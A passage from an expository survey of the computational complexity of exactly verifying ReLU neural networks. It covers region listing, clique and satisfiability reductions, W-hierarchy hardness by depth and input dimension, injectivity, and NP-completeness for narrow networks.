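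The last hidden layer dominates the running time, which is w^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in N. The algorithm can also use the same list to find the exact maximum of the network over P, by maximizing f in each region and taking the largest result.

### Two, ten and 784 inputs

With one hidden layer, the largest possible number of regions is

C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, d),

where C(w, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the w neurons. Hyperplanes without special coincidences, such as two parallel ones, reach this number. For w = 1,000 it gives the following counts.

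| Inputs d | Largest number of regions | w^d | Time at a billion regions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,501 | 10^6 | half a millisecond |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 10^30 | 8 million years |
| 784 | 1.07 × 10^301 | 10^2352 | about 10^284 years |

A network that takes 28 × 28 pixel images has 784 inputs. If it has 1,000 neurons, the bound w^d is useless because it exceeds the total number of patterns, 2^1000, or about 1.07 × 10^301. Nearly all of these patterns can occur (fewer than one in 10^75 cannot), so listing regions is no better than trying every pattern. Whenever d is at least w/2, at least half of all patterns can occur. The method only helps when the network has far fewer inputs than neurons.

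Sometimes the relevant dimension is smaller than the number of inputs. If P lies in a flat surface of dimension r, we can describe its points by r numbers and substitute them into the first layer, which gives a network with r inputs. For example, if we want to check whether a classifier keeps its label when we add the same amount u to all 784 pixels, the only input is u, and a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons creates at most 1,001 regions. If only two chosen pixels may change, the layer creates at most 500,501 regions. Froese and colleagues mention the common assumption that high-dimensional data lie near a surface of much lower dimension. This does not reduce the number of inputs in the same way, because such a surface is usually curved and P has to be a polyhedron.

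### From a graph with k colors to a network with k inputs

Region listing puts verification in XP for a fixed number of layers, but Vincent Froese and colleagues have shown that verification is not FPT in the number of inputs, d, unless FPT = W[1]. Froese and coauthors had posed the question at the learning theory conference COLT in 2025. An FPT algorithm was plausible because there is one for deciding whether a network with one hidden layer always gives different outputs for different inputs. That algorithm takes (d + 1)^d times a polynomial number of steps. For d = 10 the first factor is about 26 billion, however wide the network is.

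Their reduction starts from Multicolored Clique. Each vertex of a graph has one of k colors, and the task is to find a clique with exactly one vertex of each color. We can reduce Clique to this problem by making k copies of every vertex, one in each color, and joining two copies of different colors whenever the original vertices are adjacent. k × k Clique is the special case in which the vertices form a k × k grid and each row is a color.

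The network has one input x_c for each color c. Unlike a Boolean variable, a single real number can select one of thousands of vertices, so k inputs are enough however large the graph is. The network uses a spike of half-width h, built from three hidden neurons:

Λ_h(z) = [max(0, z + h) − 2 · max(0, z) + max(0, z − h)] / h.

This function is 1 at z = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at z = h and z = −h, and is 0 beyond those points.

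1. Give each vertex a positive whole number as its code, chosen so that no two pairs of codes have the same sum. A set of numbers with this property is a Sidon set.
2. For each color c, add up the spikes Λ_{1/8}(x_c − code of u) over all vertices u of that color. The result p_c is 1 when x_c equals one of the codes and 0 when x_c is at least 1/8 away from all of them. Froese and colleagues call p_c a penalty function, since an input far from every code forfeits a point.
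3. For each pair of colors r and q, add up the spikes Λ_{1/4}(x_r + x_q − code of u − code of v) over all edges uv between the two colors. The result s_rq is 1 when x_r + x_q equals the sum of the codes for some edge.
4. Let the output f be the sum of all the functions p_c and s_rq.

A graph with |V| vertices and |E| edges gives a network with d = k inputs, one hidden layer and H = 3(|V| + |E|) hidden neurons.

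The codes must form a Sidon set because the network uses only the sum x_r + x_q. Suppose one color had the codes 1 and 2, and another had 3 and 4. Then 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, so an edge between vertices 1 and 4 would also add a point for vertices 2 and 3, even if they weren't adjacent. Repeatedly adding the smallest number that keeps all pairwise sums distinct gives the Sidon set 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 and so on. The i-th number grows no faster than i³, so each code needs only O(log |V|) bits. Powers of two would also work, but the codes would need up to |V| bits.

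### Why the maximum reveals a clique

The output is a sum of k functions p_c and k(k − 1)/2 functions s_rq, all with values between 0 and 1. It can therefore never exceed

K = k + k(k − 1)/2.

If the graph has a clique with one vertex of each color, setting each x_c to the code of the clique's vertex of color c makes all the terms 1, so f = K.

Conversely, suppose f(x) > K − 1 for some x. Every term must then be positive, because a single zero would limit the sum to K − 1. Since p_c is positive, x_c is within 1/8 of the code of exactly one vertex of color c. For any two colors r and q, x_r + x_q is therefore within 1/4 of the sum of the selected vertices' codes. But s_rq is positive only when x_r + x_q is within 1/4 of the sum of the codes of an edge's endpoints. All these sums are whole numbers and no two pairs of vertices have the same sum, so the selected vertices must be the endpoints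 of that edge. Since this holds for every pair of colors, the selected vertices form a clique. If there is no clique, the maximum of f is therefore at most K − 1.

For k = 3 we have K = 6. Let the first color have vertices a and a′ with codes 1 and 2, the second have b and b′ with codes 4 and 8, and the third have only c, with code 13. The edges and their sums are ab (5), a′b′ (10), a′c (15) and bc (17). This graph has no clique with all three colors, and its network has 27 hidden neurons. Adding the edge ac (14) creates the clique {a, b, c} and increases the number of hidden neurons to 30.

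| Input | p₁ + p₂ + p₃ | s₁₂ | s₁₃ without ac | s₂₃ | f without ac | f with ac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 13) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| (2, 4, 13) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (2, 8, 13) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 8, 13) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| (1.1, 4, 13) | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Several inputs that don't encode a clique give f = 5, but only the input that encodes the clique gives f = 6. An exact verifier that checks whether f ≤ 5 everywhere therefore decides whether the graph has a clique with all three colors.

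We can also pose the question as one of local robustness. We label an input "high" if f(x) > K − ½ and "low" otherwise. The codes start at 1, so every p_c is 0 at the origin, and the origin is labelled "low". We set the radius in the maximum norm to the largest code, so that the box around the origin contains every selection of vertices. The label then changes within this radius exactly when the graph has the required clique. As with the 3-SAT network, we can make the radius as small as we like by rescaling the inputs, which requires larger weights.

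### Removing the biases: zonotope containment

Froese and colleagues also prove that the problem stays hard when every bias is zero. They add 1 − K to the output, so that its maximum is 1 if the graph has the clique and at most 0 otherwise. Then they add an input y and multiply each hidden bias by y and the output bias by |y|, which takes two more neurons. At y = 1 the output is unchanged. Since the spikes are symmetric, the output at (−x, −1) is the same as at (x, 1). At y = 0 the three neurons of each spike cancel, so the output is 0. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number. The new network, with d = k + 1 inputs, is therefore positive somewhere exactly when the clique exists.

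A network with one hidden layer, one output and no biases has a geometric interpretation. We can move the size of each output weight into the hidden layer and write

f(x) = Σ_i max(0, a_i · x) − Σ_j max(0, b_j · x),

where the a_i and b_j are vectors. A zonotope is the set of all sums t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + … in which every t_i lies between 0 and 1. (In the plane, two vectors give a parallelogram.) To go as far as possible in the direction x, we set t_i to 1 if a_i · x is positive and to 0 otherwise. The first sum in f is therefore how far the zonotope of the a_i extends in that direction, and the second is the same for the b_j. Zonotopes are convex, so f is never positive exactly when the first zonotope lies inside the second.

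Deciding whether one zonotope contains another comes up in robotics and control. The reduction shows that it isn't FPT in the dimension d either, unless FPT = W[1]. One can solve it by listing the corners of the inner zonotope. A zonotope generated by g vectors has O(g^(d−1)) corners, so this is fast in the plane, but the exponent again grows with d.

### The running times that the reduction excludes

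Under an assumption about how hard it is to find cliques or decide satisfiability, this polynomial-time reduction rules out the running times below for exact verification, even for networks with one hidden layer. Here F can be any computable function.

| Assumption | Status | Excluded running time |
|---|---|---|
| FPT ≠ W[1] | open | F(d) times a fixed polynomial in N |
| ETH | refuted in October 2026 | F(d) · N^(o(d)) |
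| k × k Clique Hypothesis | open | F(d) · N^(o(d)) |
| SH | open | 2^(poly(d)) · N^(O(d^(1−ε))) for every ε > 0 |

The first row holds because the number of inputs depends only on k. Verification is therefore W[1]-hard in d with one hidden layer, and hard for higher classes with more hidden layers.

For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the problem's difficulty. They show that deciding whether f is ever positive is in the class W[P], whose problems have certificates of at most F(d) · log N bits. The certificate specifies d + 1 corners of a linear region, each as the intersection of d hyperplanes. The average of the corners lies inside the region, so running the network there gives the region's activation pattern, and a linear program can then check whether f is positive anywhere in the region. With two inputs and 1,000 neurons, the certificate specifies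 three corners with two hyperplanes each, which takes about 60 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for the activation pattern.

The second row gives the bound that Froese and colleagues published in September 2026, a few weeks before the refutation. They concluded that region listing was essentially optimal. Since N is polynomial in the number of vertices v, and d is k or k + 1, a verifier with running time F(d) · N^(o(d)) would have solved Clique in F(k) · v^(o(k)) time, which ETH ruled out.

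Molter reports that the k × k Clique Hypothesis also implies the bound for Clique, so the same reasoning works under that hypothesis. We can see why the bound holds for every F by grouping rows. We divide the k rows of the grid into g groups and build a new graph whose vertices are the cliques that contain one vertex from each row of a group. We join two of these cliques from different groups if their union is also a clique. The new graph has at most about g · k^(k/g) vertices, and a clique of size g in it solves the original problem. An algorithm that takes F(g) · v^(o(g)) steps on a graph with v vertices would find it in about F(g) · k^(o(k)) steps. If g grows with k, but so slowly that F(g) stays below k, the total is 2^(o(k log k)), which the hypothesis excludes.

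The old bound for verification therefore survives unchanged, though under a newer assumption.

### A bound from the Satisfiability Hypothesis

The last row of the table is our own derivation, not a published theorem. The derivation groups clauses instead of rows. It aims to produce a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^(O(s^(1−ε))) for some ε > 0, which SH rules out. Let δ be a constant between 0 and 1.

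1. Split the clauses into k groups of nearly equal size, where k is s^δ rounded up. Each group has about s^(1−δ) clauses at most, and these mention no more than 3s^(1−δ) variables.
2. For each group, list the assignments to its own variables that satisfy all its clauses. There are at most 2^(3s^(1−δ)). These partial assignments are the vertices of one color.
3. Join two vertices of different colors if they agree on every variable that both groups mention.
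4. Build the network for this graph. It has d = k inputs, and its length N is 2^(O(s^(1−δ))).

A satisfying assignment for the whole formula gives one vertex of each color, and these vertices form a clique because they agree. Conversely, the partial assignments in a clique don't contradict each other, so they combine into one assignment that satisfies every group. Any variable that appears in no clause can take either value.

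Now suppose that a verifier runs in time 2^(O(d^a)) · N^(O(d^(1−ε))) for some constants a ≥ 1 and ε > 0. We may assume that ε is below 1. Since d is about s^δ and log N is O(s^(1−δ)), the exponent of the total running time is at most a constant times

s^(aδ) + s^(1−δ) · s^(δ(1−ε)) = s^(aδ) + s^(1−δε).

With δ = 1/(2a), the two powers of s are ½ and 1 − ε/(2a), both below 1. Building the graph and the network takes 2^(O(s^(1−δ))) steps, where the power of s is also below 1. The verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT faster than SH allows. For example, if a = 2 and ε = 0.1, then δ = ¼ and the exponent is on the order of s^0.5 + s^0.975.

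A small formula shows the construction at work. Put the first two clauses of

(X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂)

in one group and the last two in another. Both assignments that satisfy the first group make X₁ true, and both that satisfy the second make it false. The graph has four vertices and no edges, so with k = 2 the maximum of f is 2 rather than K = 3, and the formula is unsatisfiable. If we delete the last clause, the second group also accepts the assignment that makes both variables true. This assignment is now a vertex of each color, the two vertices are adjacent, and the maximum rises to 3.

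The result is also consistent with known algorithms. On these networks, region listing takes N^(O(d)) = 2^(O(s)) steps, which is no better in form than trying all assignments.

The exponent transfer theorem of Brunner and colleagues, applied to the same grouping, rules out running times of 2^(O(d^a)) times a polynomial in N for every constant a. The direct calculation goes further, since it rules out running times even when the exponent of N grows as d^(1−ε).

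SH does not rule out a verifier that takes N^(d/√log d) steps. On the networks above, this running time is 2^(O(s/√log s)), which is no faster than the October algorithms for 3-SAT. So this method can't recover the full N^(o(d)) bound from any assumption about 3-SAT. SH also does not rule out FPT algorithms with an enormous F, such as 2^(2^d). To keep that factor small, we could use only about log s groups, and a saving of d^ε in the exponent would then be only a power of log s, which is consistent with SH. FPT ≠ W[1] does rule out those FPT algorithms.

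### What the faster clique algorithm changes

Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir present the faster clique algorithm in *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good* (2026). For decades the fastest method was Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak's, which makes every clique of size k/3 a vertex of a new graph and looks for triangles there using matrix multiplication. When k is divisible by three, their method takes about v^(ωk/3) steps, where v^ω is roughly the number of steps needed to multiply two v × v matrices. Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof report in *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^{5.97}) time and O(log n) space* (2026) that the new algorithm counts cliques in v^((ω/3 − c)k) steps for every sufficiently large fixed k. The constant c > 0 depends on neither k nor ω.

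The algorithm refutes the conjecture that ωk/3 is the best possible exponent, but the new exponent is still proportional to k. The bounds in the table don't specify the constant in front of d, so the new exponent doesn't change them. The faster algorithm doesn't speed up verification either, because the reduction translates graphs into networks, not the other way round.

Jabal Ameli and colleagues note that the new algorithm, like the refutations of ETH, depends on decomposing an equality condition. If a similar method reduced the exponent for cliques to o(k), it would refute the k × k Clique Hypothesis and remove the only current support for the N^(o(d)) bound. The W[1]-hardness result would be unaffected unless that method also showed that Clique is FPT.

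The missing constant matters in practice. With ω = 2.25, the Nešetřil–Poljak method takes about |V|^(0.75k) steps. For a dense graph, the number of neurons in the network is proportional to |V|², so this is roughly w^(0.375d), up to factors that depend only on d. Even if that method had been optimal, the reduction would have ruled out only verifiers faster than this, while region listing takes about w^d steps. For w = 1,000 and d = 10, w^(0.375d) is about 2 × 10^11, and the number of regions can reach 2.7 × 10^23. "Essentially optimal" allows for this difference. A verifier that takes w^(d/2) steps would not contradict any of the assumptions in the table. At a billion steps per second, it would check a network of this size in under two weeks, while region listing could take 8 million years.

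## Does a shallow network make exact verification feasible?

A network with no hidden layers is linear, so a verifier needs only one linear program for each inequality in the description of Q. The 3-SAT reduction shows that the problem is already NP-hard with one hidden layer, so shallowness alone doesn't make exact verification feasible. Froese and colleagues point out that sparse connections and small weights don't help either. In their clique reduction, each hidden neuron has at most two nonzero weights, and all weights are bounded by a polynomial in the size of the graph.

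Depth still affects how hard verification is. For networks with few inputs, each extra hidden layer moves verification to a higher level of a hierarchy of hard problems. With unlimited depth, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

### Circuits, weft and the W-hierarchy

W[1] is the first class in the W-hierarchy, a sequence of classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on, defined using Boolean circuits. Weighted Circuit Satisfiability asks whether a circuit outputs "true" for some assignment with exactly k true inputs, where k is the parameter. A gate is large if it has at least three incoming wires, and the weft of a circuit is the largest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. A problem belongs to W[t] if it reduces to Weighted Circuit Satisfiability for circuits of weft t and constant depth, with a new parameter that depends only on the old one.

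Bläsius's *Lower Bounds* places the graph problem Clique at the first level, W[1], and Dominating Set at the second, W[2]. In Dominating Set, the task is to choose k vertices so that every other vertex has a chosen neighbor. The circuit for each problem has one input per vertex, which is true if we choose that vertex.

- For Clique, every two non-adjacent vertices get a small "or" gate that checks that at least one of them is not chosen. One large "and" gate combines the results, so the weft is 1.
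- For Dominating Set, every vertex gets an "or" gate over itself and all its neighbors, which can be large. A large "and" gate again combines the results, so the weft is 2.

Each class contains the one before it, and all of them contain FPT. Most researchers believe the classes are all different, but nobody has proved it.

### How layers simulate large gates

Froese and colleagues study whether a network f with one output has a positive output on any input, which is the complement of verifying that f ≤ 0 on all inputs. They prove that, for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, this problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the input dimension d for networks with ℓ−1 hidden layers.

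Dominating Set illustrates the proof for two hidden layers. The vertices are numbered from 1 to v, and each of the network's k inputs selects a vertex by its number.

1. In the first hidden layer, build the spike Λ_{1/8}(x_c − i) from the clique reduction for each input x_c and each vertex i.
2. For each vertex j, let T_j be the sum of the spikes for j and its neighbors over all k inputs. In the second hidden layer, two neurons compute max(0, T_j) − max(0, T_j − 1), which is T_j capped at 1. This simulates a large "or" gate, because the result is positive exactly when at least one spike is positive.
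3. In the output layer, add up the v capped values and subtract v − 1. This simulates the final "and" gate. No value exceeds 1, so the output can be positive only if all v values are positive.

If the output is positive at some x, the vertices with positive spikes form a dominating set. This set has at most k vertices, because each x_c is within 1/8 of at most one whole number. If it has fewer than k, we can add any other vertices to reach k, and the set remains dominating.

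A path of six vertices with k = 2 shows that the cap is essential. Vertices 2 and 5 dominate the path, but vertices 2 and 4 leave vertex 6 without a chosen neighbor.

| Input | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ | T₄ | T₅ | T₆ | f with the cap | f without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the cap, vertex 3, which has two chosen neighbors, would make up for vertex 6. The second hidden layer prevents this.

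For higher levels, Froese and colleagues start from formulas with t alternating levels of "and" and "or" gates, the outermost being an "and". Deciding whether such a formula has a satisfying assignment with exactly k true variables is W[t]-hard. Each additional level of gates takes one more hidden layer. An "and" of m values with sum T becomes max(0, T − m + 1) − max(0, T − m), which is positive only if all m values are positive. The network has ℓ = t + 1 layers.

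When t is odd and at least 3, all literals in the formula are negated. An input such as x_c = 1.5 selects no variable, so every negated literal would count as true. The network prevents this with extra terms that reach their maximum only if the inputs are k different integers from 1 to n. It also uses steeper "and" gates, because an "or" gate could otherwise add up many slightly positive values from false conjunctions.

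### What the higher levels add to the lower bound

A higher level of the W-hierarchy doesn't imply a longer running time. For every fixed number of layers ℓ ≥ 2, Froese and colleagues showed that, assuming ETH, no algorithm runs in F(d) · N^(o(d)) time, the same bound as for one hidden layer. Their proof takes the network from the clique reduction and adds layers that pass its output on unchanged. The k × k Clique Hypothesis therefore now supports this bound at every fixed depth.

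For two hidden layers, assuming FPT ≠ W[2] is enough to show that verification is not FPT. This assumption is weaker than FPT ≠ W[1] and could be true even if someone found an FPT algorithm for Clique.

With two hidden layers, FPT ≠ W[1] also gives a lower bound on the exponent. Molter reports such a bound for Hitting Set, the problem of choosing k of r elements so that every set in a given list contains a chosen one. Under FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm solves Hitting Set in F(k) · r^(o(k)) steps times a polynomial in the input length, provided that the o(k) term has a computable cutoff. Dominating Set is a special case of Hitting Set, and the same network, whose first hidden layer has w₁ = 3kr neurons, works for both. It follows, although no paper seems to state it, that under the same conditions no algorithm verifies networks with two hidden layers in F(d) · w₁^(o(d)) steps times a polynomial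 in N.

We can derive the Hitting Set bound by dividing a Clique instance into many small choices. We encode a clique of size q among v vertices in q log v bits and divide the bits into k groups, where k is much larger than q. Each group has about v^(q/k) settings, which become elements of the Hitting Set instance. One set per group forces us to choose exactly one setting from each. For each way to encode two non-adjacent vertices, another set contains every setting that differs from this encoding in at least one bit. If an algorithm's running time includes a factor of r^h(k), that factor is about v^(q·h(k)/k) on this instance. If h(k) is o(k), we can choose k as a function of q alone so that the factor is at most v, and Clique would then be FPT.

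This argument doesn't rule out a running time of F(d) · N^(o(d)), because N is at least the number of sets and doesn't shrink as the groups get smaller. Ruling it out still requires the k × k Clique Hypothesis.

### Injectivity, which is easier with one hidden layer

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The FPT algorithm for testing injectivity, mentioned earlier, comes from the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues and takes (d + 1)^d times a polynomial number of steps. It applies to a single ReLU layer whose neuron values are the output, with no further layer to combine them.

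One can assume all biases are 0. The layer is then injective exactly when, in every full-dimensional region, the weight vectors of the positive neurons span all d dimensions. If they don't in some region, some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and a small step in that direction from inside the region leaves the output unchanged. The algorithm searches for such a region.

1. Keep a list of neurons assumed to be positive, which is empty at first. Their inequalities define a cone of possible inputs. If their weight vectors span all d dimensions, abandon this branch.
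2. Ignore every other neuron whose weight vector already lies in the span of the list. Use linear programming to look for a point in the cone where all the remaining neurons are zero because their sums are negative. If there is one, the layer is not injective.
3. Otherwise, at least one remaining neuron has a non-negative sum at every point of the cone. By Helly's theorem, a 1923 result about convex sets, some d + 1 of these neurons are enough to cover the whole cone in this way. Try adding each of them to the list in turn.

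Each addition increases the dimension of the span by one, so a branch ends after at most d additions. With three inputs, there are at most 4³ = 64 branches, even if the layer has a million neurons. The same idea doesn't work for verification, because every positive neuron can change the output, and d of them don't determine the output's value.

The algorithm is fast only when d is small. Deciding injectivity is coNP-complete even for one layer, and ETH excluded a running time of 2^(o(H)). The reduction starts from Positive NAE 3SAT, a version of 3-SAT for which Brunner and colleagues list a linear blow-up in instance size. The remaining steps also enlarge the instance only by a constant factor, so SH now excludes 2^(O(H^(1−ε))).

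In deeper networks, the problem is no longer FPT in d unless FPT = W[1]. Hardness begins at ℓ = 3, which means two hidden layers and an output layer. The proof takes a network f from the positivity problem, adds an input t, and outputs x together with

h(x, t) = t − 2 · max(0, t) + 2 · max(0, t − f(x)).

If f(x) ≤ 0, then h increases with t, so different values of t give different outputs. If f(x) > 0, then h rises until t = 0, falls until t = f(x), and rises again. For example, when f(x) = 2, both t = −2 and t = 2 give h = −2. The new network is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive. It has one more layer than f, so deciding that a network is not injective is W[ℓ−2]-hard in d for every fixed ℓ ≥ 3.

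The difficulty of checking whether the function is convex or zero everywhere changes in a similar way. With one hidden layer, the function can bend only along the hyperplanes where neurons switch, so an algorithm can decide both properties in polynomial time by examining these hyperplanes one at a time. With a second hidden layer, the network can compute max(0, f(x)), which is zero everywhere exactly when f is never positive.

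| Question | One hidden layer (ℓ = 2) | Two hidden layers (ℓ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output positive anywhere? | W[1]-hard in d | W[2]-hard in d |
| Do two different inputs give the same output? | FPT in d, for the ReLU layer alone | W[1]-hard in d |
| Is the output nonzero anywhere? | polynomial time | W[1]-hard in d |
| Is the function non-convex? | polynomial time | W[1]-hard in d |

### One input and many layers

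With a single input and one hidden layer, w neurons cut the line into at most w + 1 intervals, so verification is easy. Each further hidden layer can multiply the number of intervals by about w. Froese and colleagues use this growth to prove that positivity is NP-hard for d = 1 when the number of layers is unlimited.

Their network packs k choices into one number. If the formula has n variables, numbered from 0 to n − 1, the input x encodes k of them as the digits of a number in base n. The network extracts the digits one by one, starting with the leading digit. For each a from 1 to n − 1, two neurons compute

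max(0, 2(x − a·n^(k−1) + ½)) − max(0, 2(x − a·n^(k−1))).

The step for each a is 0 up to a·n^(k−1) − ½ and 1 from a·n^(k−1) onward. The sum of the steps over all a is the leading digit. The network subtracts that digit's contribution from x and repeats this for the next digit in the next layer. With n = 10 and k = 3, the input 472 passes the steps at 100, 200, 300 and 400, so the leading digit is 4. The remainder, 72, gives 7 and then 2.

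After k hidden layers, the digits become the inputs of the t + 1 layers that simulate the formula, so ℓ = k + t + 1. Inputs that are not whole numbers can produce fractional digits. For example, 399.75 gives 3.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The construction still works, because the formula part can have a positive output on real inputs only if a satisfying assignment with k true variables exists.

Since the number of layers depends only on k for fixed t, positivity with one input is W[t]-hard in ℓ for every t. An FPT algorithm in ℓ would make every level of the W-hierarchy equal to FPT, so no such algorithm exists if FPT ≠ W[t] for at least one t. Froese and colleagues also showed that ETH rules out a running time of F(ℓ) · N^(o(ℓ)). Listing the regions takes w^(ℓ−1) steps times a polynomial in N, so under ETH the best possible running time had the form N^(Θ(ℓ)).

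That bound now follows from the k × k Clique Hypothesis. With t = 2 and no negated literals, the source problem is Hitting Set, and Multicolored Clique reduces to it without changing k. The elements are the vertices, and each color class is a set, so k choices must include exactly one vertex of each color. For every two non-adjacent vertices of different colors, we add a set containing all other vertices of those two colors. Our choices miss this set only if they include both non-adjacent vertices. A verifier with running time F(ℓ) · N^(o(ℓ)) would therefore find cliques in F(k) · v^(o(k)) time, which the hypothesis rules out.

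The hard networks need very precise numbers. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, the input can be any of 10^30 whole numbers, so storing it takes about 100 bits, while a standard double-precision number has 53 significant bits.

Surjectivity, the property that every real number occurs as an output, is an exception for networks with one input (d = 1). It holds exactly when the network without its biases gives outputs of opposite sign at 1 and −1, so it is easy to check at any depth. With two inputs, checking it is NP-hard.

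### Limiting both layers and inputs

The bounds for fixed ℓ and for d = 1 do not rule out a verifier that takes N^(O(ℓ+d)) steps. Such a verifier could be much faster than region listing, which takes w^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N) steps. With ten hidden layers and ten inputs (ℓ = 11, d = 10), ℓ + d is 21 and (ℓ − 1)d is 100.

Froese and colleagues ruled this out under ETH by encoding the k digits in about √k inputs, with about √k digits in each. The network extracts digits from all inputs in parallel, so d and ℓ are both on the order of √k. For k = 100 and t = 2, the network has 10 inputs and 13 layers. Since (ℓ + d)² is proportional to k, a verifier with running time F(ℓ, d) · N^(o((ℓ+d)²)) would solve the source problem in F(k) · n^(o(k)) time.

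The (ℓ + d)² bound concerns algorithms that handle all combinations of ℓ and d, and it applies when the two grow together. Some networks need a smaller exponent. For one hidden layer, region listing has an exponent of only d. Other ways of dividing the digits give a similar result. With t = 2 and any d up to k, the product (ℓ − 1)d is at most 4k, so an exponent of o((ℓ − 1)d) on these networks would again be o(k).

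The table lists what each bound relied on and what supports it now.

| Networks | Excluded running time | Original assumption | Assumption that still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed ℓ ≥ 2 | F(d) · poly(N) | FPT ≠ W[ℓ−1] | the same |
| fixed ℓ ≥ 2 | F(d) · N^(o(d)) | ETH | k × k Clique Hypothesis |
| d = 1 | poly(N) | P ≠ NP | the same |
| d = 1 | F(ℓ) · poly(N) | FPT ≠ W[t] for some t | the same |
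| d = 1 | F(ℓ) · N^(o(ℓ)) | ETH | k × k Clique Hypothesis |
| any ℓ and d | F(ℓ, d) · N^(o((ℓ+d)²)) | ETH | k × k Clique Hypothesis |

SH implies a slightly weaker form of the last bound. Grouping the clauses of a 3-SAT formula as in the derivation for few inputs, and then applying the reductions above, shows that SH rules out a running time of 2^(poly(ℓ+d)) · N^(O((ℓ+d)^(2−ε))) for every ε > 0. This is also a new derivation, not a published theorem.

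Exact verification takes polynomial time if we fix the number of layers and the number of inputs, but the exponent grows with their product. For layers of 100 neurons, the bound w^((ℓ−1)d) is 10^8 with two hidden layers and two inputs. A computer that checks a billion regions a second would finish in a tenth of a second. With five hidden layers and two inputs, or two hidden layers and five inputs, the bound is 10^20, and the same computer could need about 3,000 years.

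## Does a narrow network make exact verification feasible?

Every hard network described so far, including those with one input and many layers, has a layer that gets wider as the formula or graph grows, so a limit on width would exclude them all. But in October 2026, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that exact verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input, one output and four neurons in each hidden layer.

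The question is whether f(x) = 0 for some allowed input x. The allowed inputs are either all real numbers from 0 to 1 or only 2^n codes, one for each assignment to n Boolean variables.

| Width | Any input in [0,1] | Codes only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | open | NP-complete |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Bournez and colleagues conjecture that width 2 is already NP-hard.

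### Widths 1 and 2

In a width-1 network, each hidden layer turns a single number h into max(0, ah + b) for some constants a and b. This function either never decreases or never increases as h grows, so the same is true of the whole network. To find the range of the network's output on an interval, a verifier only has to run the network at the two endpoints.

For example, let the first hidden layer compute h = max(0, 4x − 1) and the second compute max(0, 2 − h). The output is 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, so it stays between 0 and 2. It is constant up to x = ¼, falls in a straight line until x = ¾, and is constant after that. More layers can move these two bends but cannot add a third, because each ReLU only cuts off the function from above or below.

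The method also works for several inputs and a bounded region P. Two linear programs find the smallest and largest weighted sum that can enter the first neuron, and the rest of the network has a single input.

With two neurons per layer, the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially. The function

2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it k times gives a zigzag with 2^k pieces. Listing the pieces therefore takes exponential time, but this doesn't prove that verification is hard, since another method might avoid the list.

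### Packing an assignment into one number

When the network has only one input, x, that number has to encode the values of all n variables. Its binary digits don't work for this because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions.

Bournez and colleagues write x in base 4 and use only the digits 1 for true and 3 for false:

x = a₁/4 + a₂/4² + … + a_n/4^n.

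Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag introduced this kind of encoding in 1991. A code that starts with 1 lies between ¼ and ½, and one that starts with 3 lies between ¾ and 1. A continuous function can therefore be 1 on the first interval and 3 on the second, and rise in the gap between them:

lead(x) = 1 + 8 · max(0, x − ½) − 8 · max(0, x − ¾).

To remove the first digit, the network computes

shift(x) = max(0, 4x − lead(x)).

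Two neurons per layer are enough for either function. One carries x forward while the other builds up the result over several layers.

For two variables, the codes are 5/16 (both true), 7/16 (only X₁ true), 13/16 (only X₂ true) and 15/16 (both false). Take x = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4. The function *lead* gives 1, so X₁ is true. The shift gives 4 · 7/16 − 1 = ¾, whose leading digit is 3, so X₂ is false.

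### Checking the clauses

The network keeps the code x in one register, a value it passes from layer to layer. A second register, p, starts at 0 and records which clauses are false. For each clause, the network does the following.

1. Replace p by ¾ + p/4. This puts a 3 in the first base-4 digit and moves the earlier results one place to the right.
2. Read the first digit of x. If it makes a literal in the clause true and p is at least ¾, subtract ¾ from p.
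3. Move this digit to the end of x. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all n digits have had their turn, which restores the original x.

The table shows these steps for (X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂) with the code 7/16.

| Step | Digit | x afterwards | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 7/16 | 0 |
| open clause 1 | – | 7/16 | ¾ |
| read X₁ | 1 | 13/16 | 0 |
| read X₂ | 3 | 7/16 | 0 |
| open clause 2 | – | 7/16 | ¾ |
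| read X₁ | 1 | 13/16 | ¾ |
| read X₂ | 3 | 7/16 | ¾ |

X₁ satisfies the first clause, but neither variable satisfies the second. The final p is ¾, or 0.30 in base 4. The 3 marks the second clause as false, and the 0 marks the first as true. The code 5/16 satisfies both clauses and gives p = 0.

Each layer needs one neuron for x, one for p and one for intermediate results. This proves that verification is NP-complete at width 3 when inputs are restricted to codes. Each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one code with output 0, so counting these codes is as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments.

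### Inputs that are not codes

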